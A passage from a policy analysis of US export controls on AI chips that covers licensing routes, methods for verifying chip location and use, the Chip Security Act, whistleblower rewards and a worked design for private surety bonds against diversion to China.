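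Government involvement does add a new kind of pressure. In the November 2026 rule, BIS threatened import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. A government with a trillion-dollar relationship to protect has more to lose than a data center company. But punishing an ally over one company's chips also hurts the United States, so the threat is less believable for a small breach.

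### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program does not give buyers a way around licensing. It was created under a July 2025 executive order, and the Commerce Department opened it to proposals for 90 days starting April 1, 2026. Groups of American companies could offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data storage, AI models, security and applications. A "pre-set" group offers the whole package on a continuing basis, while an "on-demand" group forms for a particular deal and supplies only what that deal requires. The Secretary of Commerce chooses the groups in consultation with other departments.

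Morgan Lewis points out that the chosen groups still have to comply with export controls. The program may give a buyer government backing and a simpler purchase, and perhaps a more favorable review at BIS, but it doesn't exempt any chip from a license requirement.

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the program as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. This concern seems reasonable, since an official label adds little to a sale Nvidia was already going to make.

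### The tiered draft of March 2026

In early March 2026 Reuters and Bloomberg reported on a draft rule that would have sorted purchases by size. The unit was Nvidia's GB300, which has more than twice the computing power of H200. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) summarizes both reports:

- **Up to about 1,000 chips:** a simpler review, with a possible exemption if the chipmaker monitored the chips after export and the buyer ran software to stop them from joining a large cluster.
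- **Up to 100,000:** possible assurances from the buyer's government.
- **Around 200,000:** possible on-site inspections by US officials. If one company owned more than 200,000 in one country, the United States would approve the sale only for an ally that gave strict security commitments and made "matching" investments in American AI. The draft didn't say how much investment would count as matching.

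The smallest tier resembled LPP but added a software condition to address LPP's main weakness, which is that a buyer can split a large order. Thirty front companies can each buy a small number of chips, and the chips become much more useful for training a large model once someone links them in one building. Splitting the order would achieve less if the software worked and the buyer couldn't remove it. The software wouldn't do much about smugglers who sell to many small users, since running a finished model often takes only a few chips.

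Few companies would have reached the top tier. TrendForce mentions Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 chips, but across four sites in the United States and Europe.

The middle tier would have affected more companies. An article from Fudan University predicted that BIS would ask buyers for the purpose of the data center, the names of the customers renting it and the design of their AI models. A company that refused might get no chips, and one that agreed might lose customers who wanted privacy. The article also describes American inspections as a threat to the host country's sovereignty. Some of this is a guess about a rule that BIS never published, but a European cloud company would have good reason to worry about giving its customer list to a foreign government.

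Americans objected too. Saif Khan, who worked on national security in the Biden administration, agreed that the rule could help prevent the spread of the technology, but he thought its worldwide reach suggested that the administration behind it wanted bargaining power over allies. A White House official told Axios that the draft didn't reflect the president's position. On March 13, about a week after the first reports, the government's website listed the draft as withdrawn.

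### Checking the buyer instead of the shipment

Apart from the exceptions for particular chips and uses, these routes save time because BIS checks whether a buyer is trustworthy and then checks each order less closely, which suits companies that order often. Suppose qualifying costs $5 million, including lawyers, security work and staff, and saves 62 days on each order. A company that buys 2,000 H200s at a time saves about $4 million per order and recovers its costs with the second order. A company that buys 100 at a time saves about $200,000 per order and needs 25 orders to recover them. Small buyers would therefore stay with individual licenses even if BIS accepted anyone who met the standard.

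Trusting the buyer also raises the cost of a mistake. Suppose a front company wants to place 20 orders of 2,000 chips each. If every order needs a license, and each review has an independent 30% chance of exposing the front, the number of orders that get through is on average

0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7²⁰ ≈ 2.3,

or about 4,700 chips. Now suppose that BIS does one thorough review at the start, with an 80% chance of exposing the front, and never looks again. The average is

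0.2 × 20 = 4 orders,

or 8,000 chips. The single review is much better than any one license review and still lets more chips through. To do as well as the repeated ones, it would have to expose about 88% of fronts.

The result depends heavily on the reviews being independent. A front that submits the same convincing lease and power contract every time may fool reviewers every time, so repeated reviews are worth the delay only if they turn up something new. If the first license review in effect decides all 20, an average of 14 orders get through, or 28,000 chips, and the single thorough review is far safer. Real licensing probably falls somewhere between full independence and this case, and one license can cover several years of shipments.

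Megaspeed had real data centers and could have looked like a good candidate for trusted status. The warning sign was the gap between its reported imports and Nvidia's count of the chips at Megaspeed's sites. BIS couldn't have found that gap by reading an application, however carefully, because it appeared only after the chips had arrived.

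## How can anyone check where exported chips are and who uses them?

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten ways to check on exported chips and their buyers. They think each could be in place within about a year. They sort the methods into three groups, which check where the chips are, who uses them and what they are used for.

A buyer can pass a check on where its chips are and who owns them, but fail a check on who uses them. The Malaysian company's 2,000 H200s could all be in the right building in Johor, with the right owner, while a Chinese company uses 1,000 of them over the internet.

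The table gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings, with the two kinds of video inspection combined. A "high" rating means that even a well-funded buyer with ties to a foreign state would find the check hard to evade. The ratings are judgments, since nobody has tested most of these methods against real smugglers.

| Method | What it checks | In use for export controls? | Effectiveness | Access needed |
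|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing a chip's replies | Location | No | High | Little |
| Visiting the data center | Location | Yes | High | A lot |
| Recalling random chips | Location | No | High | Some |
| Inspecting by live video | Location | Something similar | Medium | Some |
| Tracing shipping papers | Location | Something similar | Low | Little |
| Researching the buyer and its owners | User | Yes | Medium | Little |
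| Auditing the seller's research | User | Something similar | Medium | Little |
| Comparing the stated use with the buyer's business | Use | Something similar | Low | Little |
| Auditing the computing power each cloud customer gets | Use | No | Medium | Some |

### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite positioning doesn't work well for this purpose. The signals often can't get through a data center's walls, and they are easy to fake, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The leading alternative, delay-based location verification, uses the speed of light:

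1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

The limit is

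maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds, this gives

300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so over fiber the chip would be within about 1,000 km. It is probably closer, because cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to sign.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. A 10-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,500 km, which rules out the Chinese mainland and the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away. But the chip may not still be in Malaysia, because Bangkok and Ho Chi Minh City are also within 1,500 km. A reply within 1 millisecond would put the chip within 150 km of the landmark. Measurements from several landmarks can also narrow the area.

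A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. A chip may also fail to reply because it is in a crate, in a warehouse or broken. Avellar and Grunewald therefore warn that the method can't detect diversion in transit. It can still show that something is wrong if chips never start answering. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45% a year needed replacing. At that rate, about nine out of 2,000 chips would need replacing in a year, so 200 chips in Johor that didn't reply would stand out.

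Signed responses from the chips would have been useful in the Super Micro case, because a non-working replica can't produce them. If BIS had required one from every chip within a month of delivery, Company-1 would have had to explain the missing chips long before anyone visited.

A determined adversary could try to manipulate the timing, extract a chip's key or take over a landmark. Adding delay only makes a chip look farther from the landmark, which is suspicious. Making a chip look closer than it is would be harder, especially for thousands of chips at once, but a government with physical access to the chips might manage it.

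Even a perfect location reading doesn't show who is using a chip. A chip in Johor gives the same reading whether its user is a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese company renting it remotely from Shanghai. The reading also stays the same if the owner sells the chip to another company nearby.

The method is close to ready. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost at under $1 million for the firmware (the software built into the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The upper figure is about the price of 400 H200s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the range is based on 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. Both sources took their estimates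 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Visits, cameras and recalls

An inspector can see equipment that a ping can't detect, such as servers that have never been switched on. But the inspector needs a list of what should be there. BIS knows how many chips sellers have shipped to a site over the years, not how many are there now, and its general recordkeeping rules don't require an inventory. Inspectors also need to know whom they are talking to. One of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking staff identities against names submitted in advance and confirming that the equipment works.

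Video is cheaper, but AI can now generate a convincing fake. An inspector can make faking harder by giving staff unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code.

The most unusual proposal is to recall chips at random. BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which would check and return them. If a share *s* of the chips is missing and BIS recalls *n* of them, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is about

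1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

If half of the 2,000 chips are gone, five recalls give a 97% chance of finding at least one missing. If a tenth are gone, it takes 29 recalls to reach 95%, and if only 1% are gone, almost 300. Recalls are therefore a good way to catch a company that exists to forward chips to China, but a poor way to catch one that quietly sells a few. BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a swapped serial number.

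### Who the buyer is

Sellers already collect a buyer's name, address and incorporation papers. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would require an enhanced check, in which sellers also collect the buyer's full ownership structure, executives and main shareholders, and the address where the chips will run. Sellers would then screen all of these against US lists of restricted parties. Commercial software can do much of this, so the enhanced check could start soon, although Avellar and Grunewald do not estimate its cost.

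The software is less reliable in countries where corporate records are sparse. A company also passes if its owner has a clean record, so the check might not have caught Hao Global, a Texas company, unless someone had asked where its deposit came from. Because the check happens before the sale, it can't detect a later change in who uses the chips.

An auditor could verify that sellers do this research. But sellers would decide which customers to report, so one that wanted to avoid scrutiny could leave some out. BIS could catch omissions by comparing the reports with shipping records.

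### What the chips do

Comparing a buyer's stated use for the chips with its line of business catches obvious lies, such as when a small biology laboratory orders enough chips for a large cloud company. It won't catch a front company with a plausible business, so this check gets a low rating.

Auditing cloud companies is more promising. An auditor would use billing records and logs to calculate how much computation each customer received:

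computation = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds × number of chips.

When Avellar and Grunewald wrote this, BIS didn't directly regulate cloud access, so they treated the audits as preparation for future rules. The November 2026 rule makes the audits relevant now, but its threshold limits capacity at any one time, so an auditor would have to look for the busiest moment instead of adding up a six-month total.

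A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies, so that each sees only part of it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They concede that some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional computing power, in which case no threshold would reveal them.

### Why private firms would do much of the work

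Avellar and Grunewald don't expect BIS to carry out most of these checks itself. They argue that the agency has too little money and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 wouldn't fully make up the shortfall. They propose that exporters and private auditors do much of the checking and send the results to BIS, which would concentrate on suspicious cases.

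BIS would have to accredit the auditors, and no system for doing so exists. It would also have to build the online platform the plan relies on, keep the register of chips and follow up on the auditors' findings. Private auditors can detect a violation but can't punish it, so the plan reduces BIS's workload less than it first appears to.

A bigger problem is that if the seller chooses and pays the auditor, both have a reason to want the audit to find nothing wrong. BIS could assign auditors at random, or hold them to the conditions it set in January 2026 for laboratories that test chips bound for China, which allow the laboratories no stake in the deal beyond their fee. Neither measure would make an auditor pay for missing a diversion, but a surety would have to pay, and it could use the same checks to set its price.

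### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga and others introduced a companion bill in the House a week later. Cotton's version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every exported AI chip. License holders would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill to the full House on March 26, 2026, according to its statement *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0.

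The Chip Security Act gained support after lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence, an allegation China denies. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the annual defense bill released on December 8 includes new requirements for companies to track their chips. It would also direct the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access, which the November rule already does in part. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) confirms that the defense bill includes the Chip Security Act and reports that Congress was expected to pass the bill within days. As of December 9, the defense bill wasn't law.

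Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a detailed version in June, which negotiators may have changed since. It gives Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data center chips and allows several kinds:

- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that controls them or from another company that Commerce considers reliable
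- timed replies to a landmark server
- other methods that give Commerce enough confidence that nobody has diverted the chips to a country of concern

Commerce can choose different methods for different regions and companies, so it could carry out the law without making any chip answer a ping. The text doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would disable a chip outside an approved area) or changes to a chip's hardware. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and several other conditions were met, but it would have to notify Congress 30 days before doing so.

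*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so a dishonest buyer could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, given what happened in the Super Micro case. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long. If the June deadlines became law in mid-December 2026, Commerce would have until September 2027 to propose rules and until December 2027 to put them into effect.

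The bill also became weaker between March and June. The committee's version would have made Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism couldn't confirm that a chip was where it should be, but under the June text Commerce "may" require one. Without such a report, BIS might never learn that a chip had stopped responding.

The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) predicts that BIS would need ten employees to handle the extra work created by the committee's version of the bill, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people could write the rules and process reports, but they couldn't visit many data centers.

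### Objections from Nvidia and the industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia told Representative Bill Foster it could do what the bill requires. Foster, who cosponsored the bill, has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own software are good evidence that the method works technically. But the association is right that it is untested in one important sense, because nobody has tried it on hundreds of thousands of chips, some of them owned by smugglers.

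Critics also argued that 180 days was unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Supporters reply that the chips already contain the necessary key, so Nvidia only has to update the firmware, which IAPS estimated could take as little as six months. The June text gives Commerce a year and doesn't call for new hardware, so most of this objection no longer applies.

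It is harder to settle whether location checks are private and secure. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and that both are bad ideas. Other critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for a backdoor into encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that a timed reply would reveal nothing about a customer's work, nor the chip's exact position. That is true of the reply, but the software that sends it could have flaws. Under the June text, Commerce must study whether later, stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

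The commercial objection is that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to Americans and buy from Huawei instead. Chinese authorities have already raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips. But Huawei was far behind in quality and quantity when Transformer reported on the debate in 2025, and a Malaysian company may prefer accepting a chip that responds to pings to waiting an unpredictable number of months for a license. Some governments would probably refuse such chips on principle. Nobody has measured how many sales American chipmakers would lose.

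Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that tracking makes sense only if the US government wants to limit China's access to chips. BIS has made it less certain whether it does by approving more than 879,000 chips for China. But Blackwell chips remain off limits, and another part of the defense bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would keep them off limits for at least 18 months.

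### Easier exports for chips with security features

Verification alone doesn't shorten the wait for a license. Under the Chip Security Act, a buyer in Malaysia would still need a license, and CBO expects BIS to deny more applications if the bill passes.

Conditional export controls would offer something in return. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes looser limits for chips with approved security features than for ordinary ones. He wrote it for the Diffusion Rule's Low Processing Performance exception. Burga would have cut its yearly limit from 1,700 H100-equivalents per company to 200 in less trusted countries, but kept 1,700 for certified chips. Thirty front companies could then have ordered only

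30 × 200 = 6,000 uncertified chips

a year, instead of 51,000. They could still have ordered the full 51,000 as certified chips, but those chips would have stopped answering, or answered from too far away, once someone moved them.

BIS would certify each chip model once rather than review each shipment. The chipmaker would have to report any successful tampering and prove that the features work, and BIS could withdraw the certificate. Burga wouldn't offer the looser terms to China or Russia, because a government with enough resources might defeat the features. He cites as precedent a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough. All the major US cloud companies now offer storage that meets that standard.

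The comparison with encryption is imperfect because a stolen chip still works after it stops reporting its location, whereas well-encrypted data is useless to a thief. Burga's proposal allows for features that would slow a chip down in the wrong country, but he expects some of these to need years of research.

With that exception gone, Burga's idea could apply to licenses for Malaysia and the four other countries added in November. For example, BIS could let a buyer receive 2,000 H200s without individual review if the chips reported their location every day. BIS would still need separate limits on who rents the chips. Huizenga's June text calls for Commerce to recommend this kind of flexibility but doesn't require it to grant any.

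### Paying people to report smugglers

Employees of a server maker, reseller or data center may know that an order is false long before an inspector does. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, argues for paying them to report it. The proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give them 10% to 30% of the fine if their information led to penalties above $1 million. According to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, they could report anonymously, and BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. Foreigners could also receive rewards, which matters because most violations happen abroad.

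The maximum civil fine on $100 million of diverted chips is $200 million, so an informant could earn $20 million to $60 million. Penalties, not taxpayers, would fund the awards. A similar program at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had paid out more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025. The limited research on its effects suggests that the program reduced accounting fraud and insider trading.

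Rewards depend on the government collecting the fine. If it gets only $10 million from the violator, the informant receives $1 million to $3 million. If the violator is an empty shell company in Malaysia, the informant probably receives nothing. The program would therefore work best against large companies with something to lose, and against smugglers who need help from someone inside such a company. People sometimes report smuggling without a reward. In February 2025, Singaporean authorities arrested three people over $390 million of AI servers after an anonymous tip.

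Grunewald argues that people would not stage violations to collect rewards, as some fear, because they would lose money overall, since a $10 million fine would earn them at most $3 million. A more realistic risk is that BIS would pursue fines to fund itself. IAPS would limit that risk by letting BIS spend the money only on rewards and on running the program.

Senators introduced the bill in April 2025, and a House version followed that December. The bill isn't among the three export control bills that The Business Times lists in the defense package.

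## How would a private surety for chip exports work?

If anyone has published a detailed plan for private sureties to guarantee AI chip exports, it isn't widely known, but there are related ideas. Reletter's index page for *The Substrate*, a newsletter on AI hardware and security, lists a March 2026 post called "A sketch of market-based export controls", which responded to the tiered draft rule.

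The closest scheme with published details relies on auditors. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* describes a plan he developed with Onni Aarne, an AI governance researcher. Importers of certain goods would have to hire a private, BIS-accredited auditor, who would visit data centers at random, count the servers and inspect a few closely. BIS could make the audit a license condition, or let buyers who hire an auditor skip the license.

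Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' price. About $3,000 per inspection seems low for a visit that may involve a flight and an afternoon of opening servers, but even at ten times that, the audits would cost only 0.05% of the chips' price. The number of inspections is a more serious limit than their cost, because 420 visits in six months might cover a few hundred large data centers but not thousands of small ones.

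BIS could penalize an auditor for skipping its inspections, but an auditor that followed its approved plan and still missed the smuggling would lose only some of its reputation. In the design below, a surety would have to pay if chips were smuggled. The design is based on ordinary surety practice, and none of these writers proposed it.

### The contract

In a surety bond, the principal makes a promise to the obligee, and the surety agrees to pay the obligee if the principal breaks that promise. For a chip export, the principal would be the data center company and the obligee would be the US government. The company would promise to keep the chips at an agreed place and away from barred users.

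The penal sum is the most the surety has to pay. The surety charges a premium, usually a percentage of the penal sum each year, and keeps it whether or not there is a claim. If the surety doubts that the principal could repay a claim, it can also demand collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit.

Before issuing the bond, the surety normally has the principal sign an indemnity agreement, a promise to repay whatever the surety pays out, plus its costs. The principal's owners or parent company often have to sign too. The surety still loses money if the principal can't or won't repay, so it examines applicants much as a bank examines borrowers.

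A chip bond would have to set a fixed amount for each missing chip, as in a forfeiture bond, because nobody can work out what the United States loses when 3,000 chips reach Shenzhen. With a builder's bond, the surety typically pays what it costs the customer, up to the penal sum, to finish the building when the builder walks off the job.

### Insurance, deposits and fines

Insurance spreads accidental losses across many customers. An insurer expects to pay claims and ordinarily can't recover the money from the customer. It also usually refuses to cover harm the customer causes on purpose, and diversion is nearly always deliberate. A surety, by contrast, covers deliberate breaches and then seeks repayment from the principal.

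A deposit gives the buyer just as much to lose as a fully collateralized bond, and it is simpler. But the buyer has to put up the full amount in cash, and only the government has a financial reason to check on the chips. A surety can let a sound company keep its cash, and the surety risks its own money if it misjudges the company.

With a fine, the government has to find the violator and collect the money after the violation, which can work against a large company. Fortune (2026) reports a BIS penalty of $252 million over shipments worth $126 million. *It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up* argues for much greater use of such penalties, on the theory that chip companies would then invest in compliance as banks do. It cites TD Bank, which paid almost $2 billion over weak controls on money laundering. TD Bank had the money to pay, but a shell company in Johor would not. With a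 bond, a solvent firm would commit to paying before the chips moved.

A seller's liability also depends on what it knew. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them. A surety would owe the full amount even if the reseller had deceived it, whereas a seller that asked the right questions and believed the same lie may owe nothing.

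### A shipment from start to finish

Suppose a Malaysian data center company orders 3,333 H200s for $100 million. A smuggler could plausibly place an order this large, since CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* cites reported smuggling orders of $120 million and $103 million.

**Underwriting.** The company applies to a surety, which asks for its accounts, lease and power contract, and asks who its owners and customers are. The surety could start from the warning signs and checks in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The checks include site visits and written attestations from data centers, according to WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025). The surety sends someone to see the building, and it can turn the company down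 without giving BIS a reason.

**Bond.** The surety agrees to a penal sum of $62.5 million, or $18,750 per chip. It takes $15 million in collateral and a guarantee from the company's parent, then files the bond with BIS along with the names of everyone involved.

**Release.** BIS checks the names against its own records and confirms that the bond is in force. The seller ships the chips and gives the surety their serial numbers. This process saves time only if US law lets BIS accept the bond in place of a license.

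A server in Singapore sends the chips timed requests to check their location, and the surety's inspectors visit unannounced. A surety could require these location checks by contract without waiting for Congress, as long as Nvidia supplied the software.

**Claim.** Nine months later, 400 chips stop answering. The company has 30 days to produce them and produces 20 broken ones. BIS claims for the other 380:

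380 × $18,750 = $7.1 million.

The surety pays BIS the $7.1 million and recovers it from the collateral. If all 3,333 chips had disappeared, the surety would have paid $62.5 million, kept the $15 million in collateral and pursued the parent company for the remaining $47.5 million. If the parent couldn't pay, the surety would bear that loss. Prosecutors could still charge the people responsible, because paying the bond wouldn't make the diversion legal.

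### Terms to settle

#### Who needs a bond

Bonding the sellers would be easier, because the largest are rich and within reach of US courts. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors of Nvidia's chips, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Many small resellers operate below them worldwide. But a seller loses control of the chips on delivery, so its surety would be guaranteeing the behavior of people it doesn't know.

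Bonding whoever holds the chips makes more sense. If the Malaysian company wants to resell them, its bond should stay in force until the new owner has one. Otherwise the company could end its liability by selling the chips to a shell company for a dollar.

#### What triggers payment, and who has to prove it

The narrowest trigger would be a court's finding that someone had illegally sent the chips to China. Such findings are slow, and the evidence is often in private messages. In one smuggling case that Fortune describes, an alleged conspirator assured another that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". That message ended up in court records only because investigators obtained it, and BIS can't count on that in every case.

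The example uses the broader trigger, which is failure to account for the chips. BIS would only have to show that a chip had stopped responding or that an inspector couldn't find it. The company would then have to produce the chip or prove what had happened to it. This makes a successful claim far more likely, and the size of the bond depends mostly on that likelihood.

This would cost honest companies money, because fires destroy chips, thieves steal them and warehouses lose track of them. A 1% chance each year of losing the whole $62.5 million would cost such a company $625,000 a year on average. The contract could excuse chips that an independent engineer confirmed as destroyed. Theft is harder to excuse, because a smuggler could falsely report that chips were stolen.

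Remote use needs its own trigger, since a rented chip stays in its approved location. The company could promise to keep records of how much computing power each customer gets and to stay below the threshold for companies from restricted countries. Refusing to show the records would count as a breach.

#### How long the cover lasts

The bond should cover the chips for as long as they are worth smuggling, perhaps four years, and allow claims for diversions discovered late. Company-1 began buying its Super Micro servers in 2024, and prosecutors brought charges in March 2026. If a bond had barred claims made more than a year after a diversion, the deadline could have passed before anyone noticed.

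Many commercial bonds let the surety cancel after giving notice. Allowing this for chip exports would be a mistake, because a surety that became suspicious could cancel just before a claim. The surety should be able to refuse new shipments but should have to keep covering chips it has already guaranteed.

#### Who approves the sureties

The Treasury Department already certifies sureties for bonds owed to the federal government. It generally limits a single bond to 10% of the surety's capital and surplus, unless other firms or collateral cover the excess. Under that limit, a $62.5 million bond needs a surety with $625 million in capital and surplus, and a $500 million bond needs one with $5 billion, or several sureties working together. BIS would have to add an independence test to exclude sureties controlled by chip sellers or restricted-country companies.

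Capital requirements for sureties are essential. Without them, the cheapest bonds would come from a surety that collected premiums, checked nothing and went bankrupt at the first large claim. Buyers would have no reason to avoid it, and smugglers would seek it out.

#### What the surety may inspect

A private firm can't get a search warrant, so its powers would have to come from the contract. It would need the right to enter without notice, open servers, and read power bills and rental records. Refusing entry would have to count as a breach, or a guilty company could keep inspectors out. BIS's program for approved data centers required the centers to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and a bond could include the same terms.

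The data center's customers may dislike this. The surety has to know who rents the chips and how many they rent, but for most purposes it doesn't need to see their data or models.

### How large the bond has to be

Let *G* be what the buyer gains by diverting the chips, *B* the penal sum, and *p* the chance that a diversion ends in a paid claim. If the buyer has to bear the whole penal sum in the end, diversion loses money on average when

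*p* × *B* > *G*.

On the $100 million order, resale at 1.5 times the purchase price brings a gain of $50 million. With an 80% chance of a paid claim, the bond has to exceed

$50 million ÷ 0.80 = $62.5 million.

With a 10% chance, it has to exceed $500 million, five times the price of the chips. The table also covers other chances, with a second column for chips that resell at twice their price.

| Chance of a paid claim | Bond needed for a $50 million gain | Bond needed for a $100 million gain |
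|---|---|---|
| 80% | $62.5 million | $125 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $200 million |
| 25% | $200 million | $400 million |
| 10% | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 3% | $1.7 billion | $3.3 billion |

All these figures are for a smuggler who keeps the $50 million even when caught. If the government could also seize the profit, the two bonds for a $50 million gain would fall to $12.5 million and $450 million. But the profit is probably in a Hong Kong bank account, so it would be unwise to rely on seizing it.

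The last row of the table is probably closest to what enforcement achieves today. Most of the public evidence of smuggling that Epoch AI collected is allegations. Hsu's guilty plea and the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case cover about 19,000 chips at $30,000 each, or 3% of Epoch AI's median estimate. One defendant in the Super Micro case has pleaded guilty. The share will rise if more cases end in convictions, but a bond that paid only on a conviction would have to be impractically large.

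The chance of payment could reach 80% only with regular inspections and a broad trigger. If inspectors found 95% of diversions, as Grunewald estimates for his auditors, and 85% of the resulting claims succeeded, the chance would be about 81%. Nobody has tested either number on smugglers who prepare for inspections as carefully as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did.

The formula also hides a problem about who loses the money. In the example, the surety holds $15 million in collateral. If it can recover nothing more, a dishonest buyer faces an expected loss of

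0.80 × $15 million = $12 million,

against a gain of $50 million. The bond meets the condition on paper and the buyer should still divert the chips. The surety bears the rest, an average of $38 million for every buyer of this kind. So the bond doesn't deter that buyer at all. It gives the surety a strong reason to spot such a buyer beforehand, or to demand more collateral, and the scheme depends on how well the surety does this.

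### What the bond would cost

No market for these bonds exists, so premiums of 1% to 3% a year are only illustrative. The table gives the cost in millions of dollars, assuming the penal sum stays the same.

| Annual rate | $62.5 million bond, one year | $62.5 million bond, four years | $500 million bond, one year | $500 million bond, four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2% | 1.3 | 5.0 | 10 | 40 |
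| 3% | 1.9 | 7.5 | 15 | 60 |

Under the earlier assumptions, a 76-day delay on the same order costs about $8.3 million. The smaller bond costs less than the delay at every rate, though it saves very little at 3% over four years. The larger bond costs less only at 1% with one year of cover, and one year isn't enough.

The penal sum could shrink as the chips age. If the gain from smuggling fell by 30% a year, four years of the smaller bond at 2% would cost $3.2 million instead of $5 million. The larger bond would still cost about $25 million.

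It may seem odd to charge the same rate for both bonds, since claims on the larger one are so much rarer. If one buyer in 50 diverts its chips and the surety recovers nothing, the average claim per buyer is the same for both:

0.02 × 0.80 × $62.5 million = $1 million,

0.02 × 0.10 × $500 million = $1 million.

That is 1.6% of the smaller bond but only 0.2% of the larger one, so competition might push the rate on the larger bond well below 1%. The surety would still need capital to back $500 million, and it would pass on the cost.

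Collateral can cost more than the premium. If money costs the buyer 10% a year, putting up the full $62.5 million in cash costs $6.25 million a year, less any interest the cash earns. Full collateral for the $500 million bond would cost $50 million a year, half the price of the chips. Only a company financially strong enough to get a bond with little collateral could afford the $500 million bond, and those companies are probably the least likely to smuggle.

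Underwriting also takes time. If the surety needs 20 days to investigate a new buyer, the bond saves 56 days of a 76-day wait, worth about $6.1 million. A second order from the same buyer should go faster.

### Where the design could fail

#### Shell companies

According to rebuilding.tech, anyone can set up a shell company within hours or days for a few thousand dollars. An indemnity agreement deters such a company no more than a fine does, because the company has nothing to repay the surety with.

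But the shell has to find a surety first. With no assets and no history, it would have to put up most of the penal sum in cash or find a guarantor with substantial assets. A smuggler would need $162.5 million instead of $100 million if the bond on the $100 million order were fully collateralized, and thirty times as much to run thirty fronts at once.

Some shell companies would still get through, as Company-1 allegedly got past Super Micro's compliance staff, and a $50 million profit leaves plenty of money to bribe an underwriter. The surety has an advantage over the server maker because it earns nothing from selling the chips. Its salespeople do earn something from selling the bond, though, so it would have to keep them out of the underwriting.

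#### Buyers with a government behind them

The deterrence formula treats the buyer as a business that wants to make money. C4ADS (2026), drawing on Chinese government records and trade data, identifies universities and research institutes in China that likely acquired restricted Nvidia chips directly. A state laboratory that needs 100 chips for weapons research would expect to forfeit

100 × 0.80 × $18,750 = $1.5 million,

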